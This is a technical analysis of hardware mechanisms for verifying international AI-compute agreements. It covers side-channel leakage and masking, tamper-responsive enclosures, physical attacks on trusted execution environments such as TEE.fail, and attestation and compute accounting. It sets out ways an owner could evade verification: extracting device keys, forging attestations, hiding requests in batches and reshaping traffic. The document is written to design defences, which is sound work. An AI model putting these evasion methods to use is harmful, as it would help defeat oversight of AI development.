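A trusted processor's private key is more valuable than a session key because it lasts much longer. An owner who extracted it could sign false records for as long as the verifier trusted the device. Anyone who had recorded old traffic and its wrapped session keys could also use the private key to decrypt both years later. Designers could prevent this decryption by having both sides contribute temporary secrets to each exchange and then delete them, as web browsers and servers do.

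To exploit power leakage, an attacker compares many recordings of the device's power use with the power use expected for each possible key. The early steps of AES handle the key one byte at a time, so the attacker can test 256 possibilities for each byte instead of 2<sup>256</sup> for the whole key. The attack gets easier the more often the device uses the key. At full NVLink speed, an H100 would encrypt about 28 billion outgoing blocks per second. The device uses its private key much less often, to unwrap one session key per partner when a cluster forms. That is 64 uses in the cluster where each accelerator has 64 partners, and 99,999 in the all-to-all cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

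An owner could restart the cluster repeatedly to get more recordings, so the trusted processor should limit restarts. Meta's Llama 3 training had about eight unexpected interruptions a day, so a limit of 20 restarts a day would leave room for them. At that limit, with 64 partners, the owner could still record about 470,000 uses of the private key in a year, so the key needs further protection.

### Constant timing, noise and masking

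A constant-time circuit takes the same number of steps whatever the key and data are. AES software that looks up values in a table may not run in constant time, because a lookup is faster when the value is already in the processor's cache. Dedicated link-encryption circuits can avoid this problem by spending a fixed number of clock cycles on every block. But constant timing does not hide differences in power use.

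Designers can add electrical noise to obscure those differences, but noise alone is a weak defence because the number of recordings an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the noise variance σ².

Masking makes noise much more effective. It splits each secret value into several random shares, which, as Gigerl, Mangard and colleagues (2023) explain, reveal the secret only to someone who observes all of them. To split a secret *x* into three, the circuit draws two random values, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and calculates the third share as

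*r*<sub>3</sub> = *x* XOR *r*<sub>1</sub> XOR *r*<sub>2</sub>.

The circuit works on the shares without ever reconstructing *x*. It draws new random values each time, so an attacker cannot repeat an operation and average the recordings to get a clearer view of one share.

Instead, the attacker has to combine measurements of all the shares. In the standard analysis, this means multiplying them, which also multiplies their noise. With *d* shares, the variance of the product is roughly σ<sup>2*d*</sup>, and the number of recordings needed grows in proportion:

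recordings needed ∝ σ<sup>2*d*</sup>.

The table gives the resulting factors, with the variance measured relative to the strength of the leak.

| Noise variance σ² | One share (no masking) | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In *Prouff & Rivain's Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, Masure simulates masking with two to six shares. Given enough noise, each extra share reduced the leaked information by about the same factor, so security rises exponentially with the number of shares.

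The first row shows that masking adds little protection without noise. This is a particular problem when the attacker owns the hardware, because the owner may be able to reduce the noise, perhaps by leaving the accelerator idle. Reducing the variance from 100 to 10 would make three shares a thousand times less effective at protecting the key. The trusted processor therefore needs its own source of noise inside the enclosure and should not rely on a busy accelerator to hide its activity.

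Masking also requires the shares to leak separately. Signals in a circuit can briefly mix before they settle, so designers insert registers (small memory cells) to keep them apart. An attacker who opened the chip and read every share directly would defeat masking.

### What masking costs on a fast link

The S-box, the step that substitutes one byte for another, is the hardest part of AES to mask. The other steps can mostly process each share separately. *MaskedHLS* (2024) tested four ways of masking an S-box, and the results took up 33 to 56 times the area of an unmasked one. Much of that area came from registers, which made the masked S-boxes nearly seven times as large on average. The paper's tool generates these circuits automatically, so hand-made designs may be smaller.

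The increase is much smaller for a complete AES circuit. *RS-Mask* (2019) compares an unprotected circuit with an established form of masking and a new scheme that also resists attacks that deliberately cause errors. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) gives figures for masking a whole neural-network accelerator on a reconfigurable chip.

| Protected circuit | Area compared with unprotected | Effect on speed |
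|---|---|---|
| AES S-box, four schemes | 33–56 times | Not comparable |
| Complete AES, established masking | About 1.75 times | 19% lower throughput |
| Complete AES, masking plus error protection | About 3.5 times | 23% lower throughput |
| Neural-network accelerator | 5.4–6.8 times | About 3% more delay |

Few owners would accept an accelerator several times larger, so masking is more realistic for the cipher and the trusted processor. The area it would add to the cipher depends on the link. Graphcore's security features, including four encryption engines, occupied less than 1% of its chip, so even if all of that area grew 3.5 times, it would stay under 3.5%. For an H100's NVLink, the earlier upper limit of 14% of the chip would become 49%. The real share would probably be much lower, but masking could still make a small area overhead large.

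Masking also needs random bits. The AES circuit in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) uses *d*(9*d* + 1) of them per clock cycle for *d* shares, which is 38 for two shares and 84 for three. It substitutes one byte per cycle, and a 16-byte block needs at least 160 substitutions. With two shares, the circuit therefore needs nearly 50 random bytes for every byte encrypted. At full NVLink speed, that would be about 43 terabytes per second, 14 times the H100's memory bandwidth. A practical design for such a link would need a masking scheme that uses far less randomness.

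Engineers have made faster masked circuits with Intel's advanced manufacturing process. *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* reports measured resistance to power and electromagnetic attacks at 7 gigabits per second. *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* reports no sign of leakage in a billion recordings. The 12% increase in its area comes from protection against deliberately caused errors, not from masking.

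A billion recordings is a demanding test, but an owner making a thousand a second would have that many in under 12 days. The engines are also slow for AI interconnects. An 800-gigabit network card would need about 114 of the 7-gigabit engines for traffic in one direction. An H100's NVLink would need more than 1,000 of them, or about 56 of Graphcore's unmasked engines. The multiplication that produces GCM's authentication tag would need protection too.

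Frequent key changes could make masking the whole stream unnecessary. A small masked circuit would derive a new key for each packet, and fast unmasked circuits would encrypt the packet with it. Engineers have tried this approach, called leakage-resilient encryption, on small test chips. With 4-kilobyte packets, an H100's NVLink would need about 220 million new 256-bit keys per second, or 7 gigabytes of key material per second. About eight of the 7-gigabit-per-second engines could produce that much.

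Each key would encrypt 256 blocks of data, and designers would have to show by measurement that an attacker could not recover the key from so few blocks. The receiver would also have to reject repeated packets before decrypting them. Otherwise the owner could resend one packet many times and record side-channel leakage from the same key each time.

### Leakage from accelerators

Protecting the cipher does not hide what the accelerator does with the decrypted data. A chip developed at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and presented in 2024, addresses both problems. It performs AI calculations inside its memory and is meant for devices such as smartphones. Its designers split the data into shares and simplified the calculations so that they needed no fresh random bits. They also encrypted the part of the model stored outside the chip, using a key that the chip generates from tiny manufacturing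 differences.

According to MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing*, the chip's designers could not recover any real information from it after millions of attempts, whereas about 5,000 samples were enough to extract information from an unprotected chip. The protection made the chip larger and less energy-efficient, but MIT News gives no figures. The test result is encouraging evidence that an accelerator can resist attacks that use power measurements, though the designers tested their own work and the chip is far smaller than one in a data centre. Maitreyi Ashok, the lead author, warns that adding even a little security to a finished design is prohibitively expensive. A firmware update to existing accelerators is therefore unlikely to provide comparable protection.

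Side channels would remain a problem even if the data stayed encrypted throughout the calculation. Some cryptographic methods let several parties calculate together without showing each other their data, or let a computer work directly on encrypted data. In *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) warned that someone who "listened" to the chip might still recover model weights. She argued that the right cryptography can stop such attacks and can scale, though it has high overhead. Her team, which is working on flexHEG, also wants an accelerator to prove to the trusted processor that it ran the declared calculation, without revealing users' data. She had no demonstration to show in May 2025.

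Researchers have found leaks in commercial GPUs. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered parameters of a small neural network from Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in large AI models. They held a probe close to a small GPU made for robots and similar devices. Running many calculations at once normally makes an individual signal harder to find, but many of these calculations used the same weights, so their combined signals made the leak stronger.

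Their second experiment tested whether an attacker has to be that close. They placed an antenna a metre from a consumer graphics card, behind glass, while it ran a language model with about a billion parameters. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation. After two million recordings, their analysis ranked the correct eighth weight near the top of 5,106 candidates. Horvath and colleagues do not consider this a practical attack yet, and extracting a whole model would take enormous computing power. But a thief who already had the public version of a model might need to extract only the small set of weights that fine-tuning changed.

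According to Horvath and colleagues, a metal shield would block leakage at that distance, but it would not stop an attacker with direct access to the chip. A flexHEG enclosure could serve as the shield. Its power cable would also need filtering, because the current leaks information too.

Other leaks can be measured without an antenna. *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings to learn about transformer models, the type behind today's chatbots. Users can get these readings without special privileges, even on a virtual GPU. The researchers reported the weakness to Nvidia. Users' text may also be at risk. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) investigates how to extract prompts and answers from the radiation of small devices that run language models.

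These leaks mainly threaten the owner and its customers, though some could help a verifier. In the antenna experiment, the radiation clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated, which could help outsiders check a company's reported inference computation. But a sensor precise enough to pick up prompts or weights could also be used to spy. Owners may accept a sensor only if it records at low resolution or its raw data stays inside the enclosure.

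### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides what a message contains, but not necessarily its size, timing or destination. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) showed how much these details can reveal on NVLink, using the GPU's traffic counters and the delays that one program's transfers cause for another's. The counters showed the size and direction of transfers, including those of other users.

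The researchers could tell from the counters which of 18 scientific and AI programs was running, with an F1 score of 97.78%. This score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, and 100% is perfect. They could also identify which of 50 cartoon characters another user was rendering, with a score of 91.56%. On Google's cloud, the same kind of attack worked between separate virtual machines, which customers had assumed would keep their activity private, with a score above 88%.

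Zhang and colleagues tested only unencrypted links, on the P100 and V100, GPUs two or more generations older than the H100. Encryption would not have hidden what they measured, since an encrypted transfer is about the same size as an unencrypted one and takes about as long. They suggest restricting access to the counters and giving programs a less precise clock. Nvidia's confidential computing already turns the counters off, but that alone does not remove the delays.

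The harm falls on cloud customers and on owners whose competitors can watch their traffic, since an owner learns little from the traffic of its own job. A pattern of transfers might show how a developer divides a model between accelerators. The verifier can use the same pattern as evidence of how the accelerators are working together, though the owner can reshape its traffic to mislead the verifier.

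Padding hides the pattern by adding meaningless data. On the NVLink versions that Zhang and colleagues tested, packets carried between 32 and 256 bytes of data. Padding every packet to 256 bytes would make the smallest payloads eight times as large. To hide timing, the link would have to transmit at a constant rate, so a link that is normally busy a quarter of the time would carry four times as much data. To hide destinations, each accelerator would also have to send dummy messages to accelerators it did not need to contact. The encryption circuits would also have to run constantly, as in the random-sampling scheme.

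Padding would hide nothing from a trusted processor on the data path, because the processor handles the real messages before the dummy data is added. But it would make network taps and power meters much less useful to a verifier who relied on them as an independent check. A compromise would be to pad traffic inside a rack, which could otherwise reveal how the owner has divided its model, and leave traffic between racks unpadded. The verifier could then still see from outside which racks were working together and compare that with the trusted processors' records.

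## Physical tampering and the protective enclosure

Encryption protects data while it travels between accelerators, but an accelerator has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with it. The trusted processor also has to store its keys. The secure enclosure has to keep the owner from reaching the accelerators and the trusted processor with a probe, because with that access the owner could copy the keys or alter the circuits, for example to reset the count of operations.

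The enclosure determines how much encryption the system needs. Data can stay unencrypted inside it, but every link that crosses its wall needs encryption.

### Where to draw the boundary

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to a whole data centre. If the boundary is the accelerator die, the system has to encrypt even the traffic to HBM, the fastest stream in the machine. A boundary around the whole package keeps HBM inside. Nvidia's confidential computing on the H100 takes this approach and leaves the contents of HBM unencrypted.

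Extending the enclosure to the board or the tray does little to reduce the amount of traffic that must be encrypted. In an NVL72 rack, the NVLink switches sit in separate trays, so NVLink traffic between any two accelerators leaves the tray, even when both accelerators are in the same one. Only an enclosure around the entire rack removes the need to encrypt this traffic.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Links that need encryption | Hardware faults at the Llama 3 rate |
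|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1 | HBM, NVLink, PCIe | Less than one in 7 years |
| Package | 1 | NVLink, PCIe | One in 7 years |
| Board in an NVL72 | 2 | NVLink, network cables | One in 4 years |
| Tray in an NVL72 | 4 | NVLink, network cables | One in 2 years |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | Network cables | 10 a year |
| Building | 16,000 | Cables leaving the building | 6 a day |

The last column matters because every repair inside an enclosure means opening it. Meta's training of Llama 3 had 47 planned interruptions besides the 419 unexpected ones mentioned earlier, or nearly nine a day in total. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems, which is about six hardware faults a day, or one per accelerator every seven years. This is only a rough guide to how often technicians would need to open an enclosure, because a restart clears some faults, others occur in cables or switches outside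 the enclosure, and newer accelerators may fail more or less often.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure once it is closed. A large enclosure would then need spare accelerators to replace any that failed. If each of the ten faults a year in a rack disabled one accelerator, the rack would need about 14% more accelerators for every year of service. That is far above the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would accept under regulation. Spares also work better in an NVL72, whose central switches can bypass a dead accelerator fairly easily, than in the grid that connects Google's TPUs, where a failure disrupts the routes between the other TPUs.

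An owner could also use repairs as cover for an attack by reporting a working device as faulty or lost and then taking it apart. With six real faults a day, one or two false reports would not stand out, so inspectors would have to account for every device that left service.

A chip-scale enclosure has other advantages. Manufacturers could add it early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rebuild microscopic wiring, to get through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing a larger enclosure around the small one to keep such tools away from the chip. The larger enclosure would be easier to develop if it matched the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, because engineers would not have to fit it to each accelerator model.

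### Recording a break-in or reacting to it

A tamper-evident enclosure can use seals, locks and cameras similar to those that monitor nuclear materials. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting these methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years.

Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but an attacker would find it hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable basis for verification if inspectors can visit and the verifier can tolerate some misuse before they arrive.

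A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a break-in while it is happening. The usual method is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the walls and measure its electrical resistance or capacitance continuously. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes the reading. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves, whose reflections depend on the exact arrangement of everything inside. The experiments that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes, so they do not show whether radio sensing would detect a glass or plastic tool.

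Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't stop it by disabling one. The sensors also need a battery, because the owner controls the mains supply. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power also triggers the response.

Designers can avoid the battery by deriving a key from the enclosure itself, using it as a physically unclonable function (PUF). Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences in every mesh, and a circuit can measure them and convert the result into a secret key. The device does not have to store the key while switched off. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key it needs to sign attestations or decrypt important data.

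Measuring the mesh and producing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can react in milliseconds. A fast attack on a running device might therefore succeed unless the enclosure has active sensors as well as the mesh. The key also has to pass through ordinary wires and registers when the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there with microscopic probes or a laser. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without destroying the mesh.

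### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

For verification, a tamper-responsive enclosure only has to erase the device's keys and confidential data, so that the device can no longer produce valid attestations. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any device that stops sending it.

Erasing keys isn't enough for enforcement, because an accelerator without keys can still do arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable it permanently:

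- **Capacitors** charge during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into critical parts of the chip. They require no change to the accelerator die, so engineers could add them to existing designs.
- **Antifuses** are tiny gaps in the circuit that a high voltage closes for good. Designers could spread thousands or millions of them through a new chip and make it stop working once they close, but they cannot add them to chips that already exist.
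- **Nanothermite**, a material that reacts and releases intense heat, could destroy parts of the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

False alarms are much more expensive with these mechanisms than with a tamper-evident enclosure, where they require only an inspection. If each of 100,000 accelerators had one false alarm every thousand years, the owner would lose about 100 of them a year. A saboteur might also trigger the response deliberately across a whole data centre. Petrie and colleagues list resistance to such attacks as a requirement, but it may be difficult to meet, because a sensor that reacts to any unusual heat or voltage also reacts when an outsider causes it.

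### Getting the heat out

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure has to let this heat escape without leaving an opening for a probe. To do this, its wall can either sit between the chip and the cooler or surround both.

A wall between chip and cooler must be thin and conduct heat well. For a wall of thickness *L* and thermal conductivity *k*, covering a die of area *A* that gives off power *P*, the temperature difference across the wall is

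Δ*T* = *PL* ÷ (*kA*).

Petrie and colleagues apply this to a 700-watt die of 820 square millimetres behind 2 centimetres of copper. The temperature difference across the copper is about 42 °C, so the die would reach 62 °C if the outer surface stayed at 20 °C. The B200 spreads its heat over two dies, so the result for each would be similar.

Solid copper would therefore work, but a tamper-detecting mesh commonly sits on a plastic film, which conducts heat less than a thousandth as well as copper. By the same formula, a film a tenth of a millimetre thick with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree would add about 285 °C. A mesh in this position would need a different backing material.

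If the enclosure surrounds the cooler as well, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Air could flow through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and radio sensing could detect changes to the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. This would avoid an open channel through the wall, but it would add a pump and pipes inside the enclosure that could fail.

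### What certification covers

The closest existing products are hardware security modules, small computers that guard cryptographic keys for banks and similar users. The US government certifies them under the FIPS 140 standard, which has four levels. At level 4, the enclosure must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase unprotected secrets. The device must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures or shut down safely.

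In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at this level, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM device in 2001 by exploiting its software, without opening the enclosure. The lack of public breaks is only modest evidence of strength, because the makers reveal little about their defences and a government that had found a way in would probably keep quiet. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at an unknown cost per device.

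The certificate would be more relevant to verification than to enforcement, since level 4 requires a device to erase its secrets but not to destroy itself. Accelerators also produce far more heat than these modules, reach temperatures that could upset the calibration of tamper sensors, and have more connections, which may also be more delicate. Petrie and colleagues propose a modified version of the certification for flexHEG. No manufacturer appears to have shown a comparable enclosure working on a data-centre accelerator.

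### Three attacks on encrypted memory

Commercial confidential computing generally has no tamper-responsive enclosure. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed how cheaply someone with physical access could defeat it. The attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, targeted Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect programs or whole virtual machines from a server's operator. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for such a protected area.)

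All three attacks exploited the connection between the processor and its memory modules, which plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts the data it stores in them, but the attacks showed that this encryption was too weak to stop someone who could physically reach the connection.

| Attack | Protection defeated | Memory generation | Reported equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
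| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of attestation and other signing keys |

Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes after an earlier attack by the same team, but KU Leuven says the new one shows that the underlying hardware remains exposed. The university also says the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard.

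Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack on Intel SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack used readily available second-hand electronics. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen attestation key lets an attacker pass as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

Much of the same group then extended the work to DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 and extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all current security updates. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system. That requirement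 might stop a passing technician, but the machine's owner normally controls the operating system.

Intel and AMD say they never promised protection against attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM. This position is consistent with products sold to customers who trust their cloud provider to guard the building.

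AMD does sometimes fix weaknesses outside its stated scope. In December 2025 it released updates for a different weakness that also required physical access to exploit, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to repair. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change its memory encryption with an update, so existing processors will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

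### What the attacks mean for encrypted interconnects

The encryption on an interconnect would be stronger than the encryption these attacks defeated. Chuang and colleagues blame a design in which the same data can produce the same encrypted result each time. AES-GCM prevents this repetition on an interconnect by using a new nonce for each message. Intel's older processors for personal computers had better protection than the newer design but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory, while the newer design covers up to a terabyte.

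The three attacks therefore do not apply directly to a link encrypted with AES-GCM. They would matter for a trusted processor that kept its secrets in ordinary memory modules outside the enclosure. The flexHEG design puts all of the accelerator's memory inside the enclosure. None of the attacks had to get past a mesh or similar sensors, so they are good evidence that an enclosure is necessary but little evidence of how well one would resist tampering.

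The damage to attestation is more serious. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to pass checks for Nvidia's confidential computing while running work on an unprotected GPU. They did not need to break into the GPU, because they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and used the forged Intel attestation to make the combination look trustworthy. A verifier who relied on a secure accelerator could be deceived in the same way if an ordinary server processor attested to the rest of the machine.

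*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, concludes that attestation describes hardware and software but not who physically controls them. Several blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation join. After the attacks, every affected network that published a response either already had further admission controls or added them. Intel has published a scheme in which a data centre operator signs a statement that a particular processor is in its custody.

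Such a statement is of little use when the operator is the party being checked. Someone else would have to confirm where the hardware is and that nobody has opened it, which would again require inspectors.

### When one broken device is enough

Petrie and Aarne's case for imperfect security assumes that an owner would have to defeat many enclosures to commit a large violation. If opening one enclosure without setting off its sensors cost $100,000, tampering with 10,000 accelerators one by one would cost $1 billion. Inspectors who tested one device in a thousand would also almost certainly find at least one altered device.

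This argument assumes that the owner must tamper with every accelerator it wants to misuse. It fails if the owner can open one device, take its key and sign false certificates for 10,000 unprotected accelerators. The cost then falls to $10 per accelerator, and the inspectors have a 0.1% chance of testing the device that the owner opened. TEE.fail showed that a key from one machine could sign forged attestations on any other. How useful a stolen key is depends on whether the verifier would notice that it had signed certificates for many accelerators.

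Enforcement can have a similar weak point. A PUF could protect firmware that the accelerator needs to run, so opening the enclosure would leave the chip useless. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all of their devices, and a single employee of the manufacturer might leak it. Antifuses are safer in this respect because an attacker has to stop them from closing in each chip separately.

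## Whether information leaving the chip can be trusted

A verifier sees little of what happens inside a data centre and relies mostly on signed statements from trusted processors, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count in such a statement could be wrong or the signature forged, even if the other is sound. The data centre's owner worries instead that the message might secretly carry more than the agreed statement.

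### Checking the accelerator's answers

The trusted processor gets its most reliable evidence at the interlock. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues thought the processor could rely on the data passing through it and on its own clock, even if the accelerator reported false information. They were less sure about memory contents and usage meters, which the owner may be able to fake.

Random recomputation tests the accelerator's answers instead of its meters. If the trusted processor can recheck one result in 192, as Petrie and Aarne would like, and *n* results are false, the chance of finding at least one is

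1 − (191/192)^*n*.

The check has a 99.5% chance of exposing an accelerator that returns 1,000 false results, a 41% chance if it returns 100 and a 0.5% chance if it returns one. An accelerator that skipped a large multiplication and made up the results could return up to 100 million wrong numbers, so the check would almost certainly expose it.

The accelerator must commit to its results before the trusted processor reveals which ones it will check. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which hashes the results, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one hash remains. That last hash commits the accelerator to every result, and a short chain of hashes can later prove that a particular result was among them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the full record of a language model's calculation took 5.8 milliseconds.

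Recomputation shows that the results follow from the inputs, but not that the inputs are real. An owner who can fake memory readings could present two invented matrices and their correct product. To prevent this, the trusted processor would have to link the inputs to data it observed passing through the interlock, and read the inputs before the accelerator overwrote them. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether designers can make deception harder with each additional operation, so that an owner could not fool every check with one modification.

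### Work that nobody declared

Even a perfect check of declared operations would miss undeclared ones. An accelerator could do all its declared work correctly and train a forbidden model in the time left over, so the verifier must also account for the remaining capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier tests the register, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

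The register has to account for nearly all of the accelerators' time. If it accounted for 90% of the time of 100,000 H100s, the other 10% would be enough for 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, which is the EU's threshold. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that trusted processors issue receipts for idle time too. An owner that ran only scientific simulations could combine a month's receipts to prove that none of its accelerators had done any AI work.

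A chip that is busy all day may still have spare capacity. The 400 trillion operations per second assumed for an H100 are about 40% of its maximum with 16-bit numbers, because it often waits for data. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. While a model generates answers, the accelerator spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and an extra request may add little to that time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists adding unreported requests to a batch as a way to hide computation on a monitored server, though rounding errors may help expose these requests.

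### Rounding errors as noise and as evidence

Computers round the results of floating-point operations, so the order of additions can change a sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. The sum (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, because the computer rounds 257 down to 256 each time, but 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. Accelerators split long sums among many circuits in a way that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size.

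These differences can change what a model writes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the token it rated most likely. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs on a GPU differed from the first run. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct calculation may therefore fail a bit-for-bit comparison. Over a long training run, the differences can add up until two honest runs produce different models, so an auditor would do better to repeat short stretches of training from saved intermediate states than to compare the final weights.

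Karvonen and colleagues' method allows for small differences between the server's results and the verifier's. Both use the same random seed to choose tokens, and more than 98% of the tokens then match. With 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether a server had secretly reduced the precision of the model's weights to 4 bits. Checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the verifier can process the whole answer at once. But small deviations were harder to find in one model when the honest servers used a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs, since their results already varied more.

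Cankaya argues that a verifier with the right information does not need to allow for differences between its results and the original ones. On several Nvidia GPUs, unmodified software gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same, except in a few kernels that add numbers in the order they arrive. The verifier does not need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that reproduces the rounding of several GPU models, and tested it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters.

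If the owner reports a batch of four requests but runs a larger one, the rounding errors in the results for those four will often change, which can expose the extra requests. But some batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never had any effect, so rounding errors might reveal that a hidden request existed but not what it was.

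Special kernels can make results independent of batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one set slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and still depends on the GPU's architecture. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek claims a much smaller slowdown for its own kernels. Such kernels would make it easier for a verifier to repeat a calculation, but they would also remove the trace of a hidden request. All these measurements come from inference, so it is less clear how well bit-exact checks would work for training on thousands of accelerators.

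### From device key to signed claim

Once the trusted processor has a reliable measurement, it has to convince a distant verifier that the measurement came from genuine hardware. A typical chain would work as follows:

1. The trusted processor generates a key pair during manufacture and keeps the private key inside.
2. The manufacturer, or each monitoring party under a treaty, adds the public key to its own signed key table.
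3. When the device starts, its secure boot hardware checks the firmware and records a hash of it.
4. The trusted processor signs the claim together with the firmware hash and a fresh number from the verifier, which prevents the owner from reusing an old certificate.
5. The verifier finds the public key in the table, checks the signature and compares the firmware hash with that of the published code.

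Each link can fail in its own way.

| Failure | What the owner could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen device key | Sign false claims in the name of a genuine device | Computing capacity that no certificate explains |
| False entry in the key table | Pass off an ordinary computer as a trusted processor | Another party's table, or an inspector who finds no such device |
| Stolen key for signing the table | Add any number of false entries | Another party's table |
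| Accelerator diverted before it receives a trusted processor | Compute without producing any certificates | Factory records, power use or intelligence |

A stolen key is most dangerous when combined with diverted chips. If an owner understates the work done on registered accelerators, some of their time is left unexplained, but no one expects the owner to account for time on unregistered chips. The key table therefore also needs a reliable register of chips. Petrie and Aarne would also like signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, since a device may stay in use for years.

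Companies were developing a software version of this chain in early 2025. Petrie and Aarne describe a system from EQTY Lab in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the first software loaded. A temporary key then signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check what the machine ran, but the owner can still run other software without recording it. The system also depends on commercial processors of the kind whose attestation keys researchers extracted in 2025.

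Independent evidence helps against forged certificates as well. A lie with a 20% chance of passing each of three independent checks has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. An electricity meter could provide one check. If each H100 draws 700 watts and performs 400 trillion operations per second, 10²⁵ operations would use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours, so a meter reading of twice that would need an explanation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes network taps that would log random samples of the traffic, which could provide another check. Parties that cannot agree on any chip to trust could also use these taps.

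### Reducing the claim to the minimum

A full training record would let a verifier check almost anything but would also expose the developer's trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues propose that the trusted processors check the details locally and sign a simpler claim.

| Signed claim | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| This model was trained in exactly this way | The data, the design and the training method |
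| A model with this hash was trained with X operations | The exact amount of computation |
| A model with this hash was trained with fewer than Y operations | Only that the total is below the limit |

The hash lets the verifier confirm later that the claim refers to a particular model, without receiving the weights beforehand. Hashes can reveal more about training data, because anyone with a copy of a public dataset can compute its hash and check whether it appears in the record. The trusted processor can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the data before hashing.

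Small claims can also reveal more when combined. If a verifier could choose a new limit for each question, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow a total between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations to within about half a percent. The parties should therefore agree on the limits in advance and restrict how often the verifier may ask.

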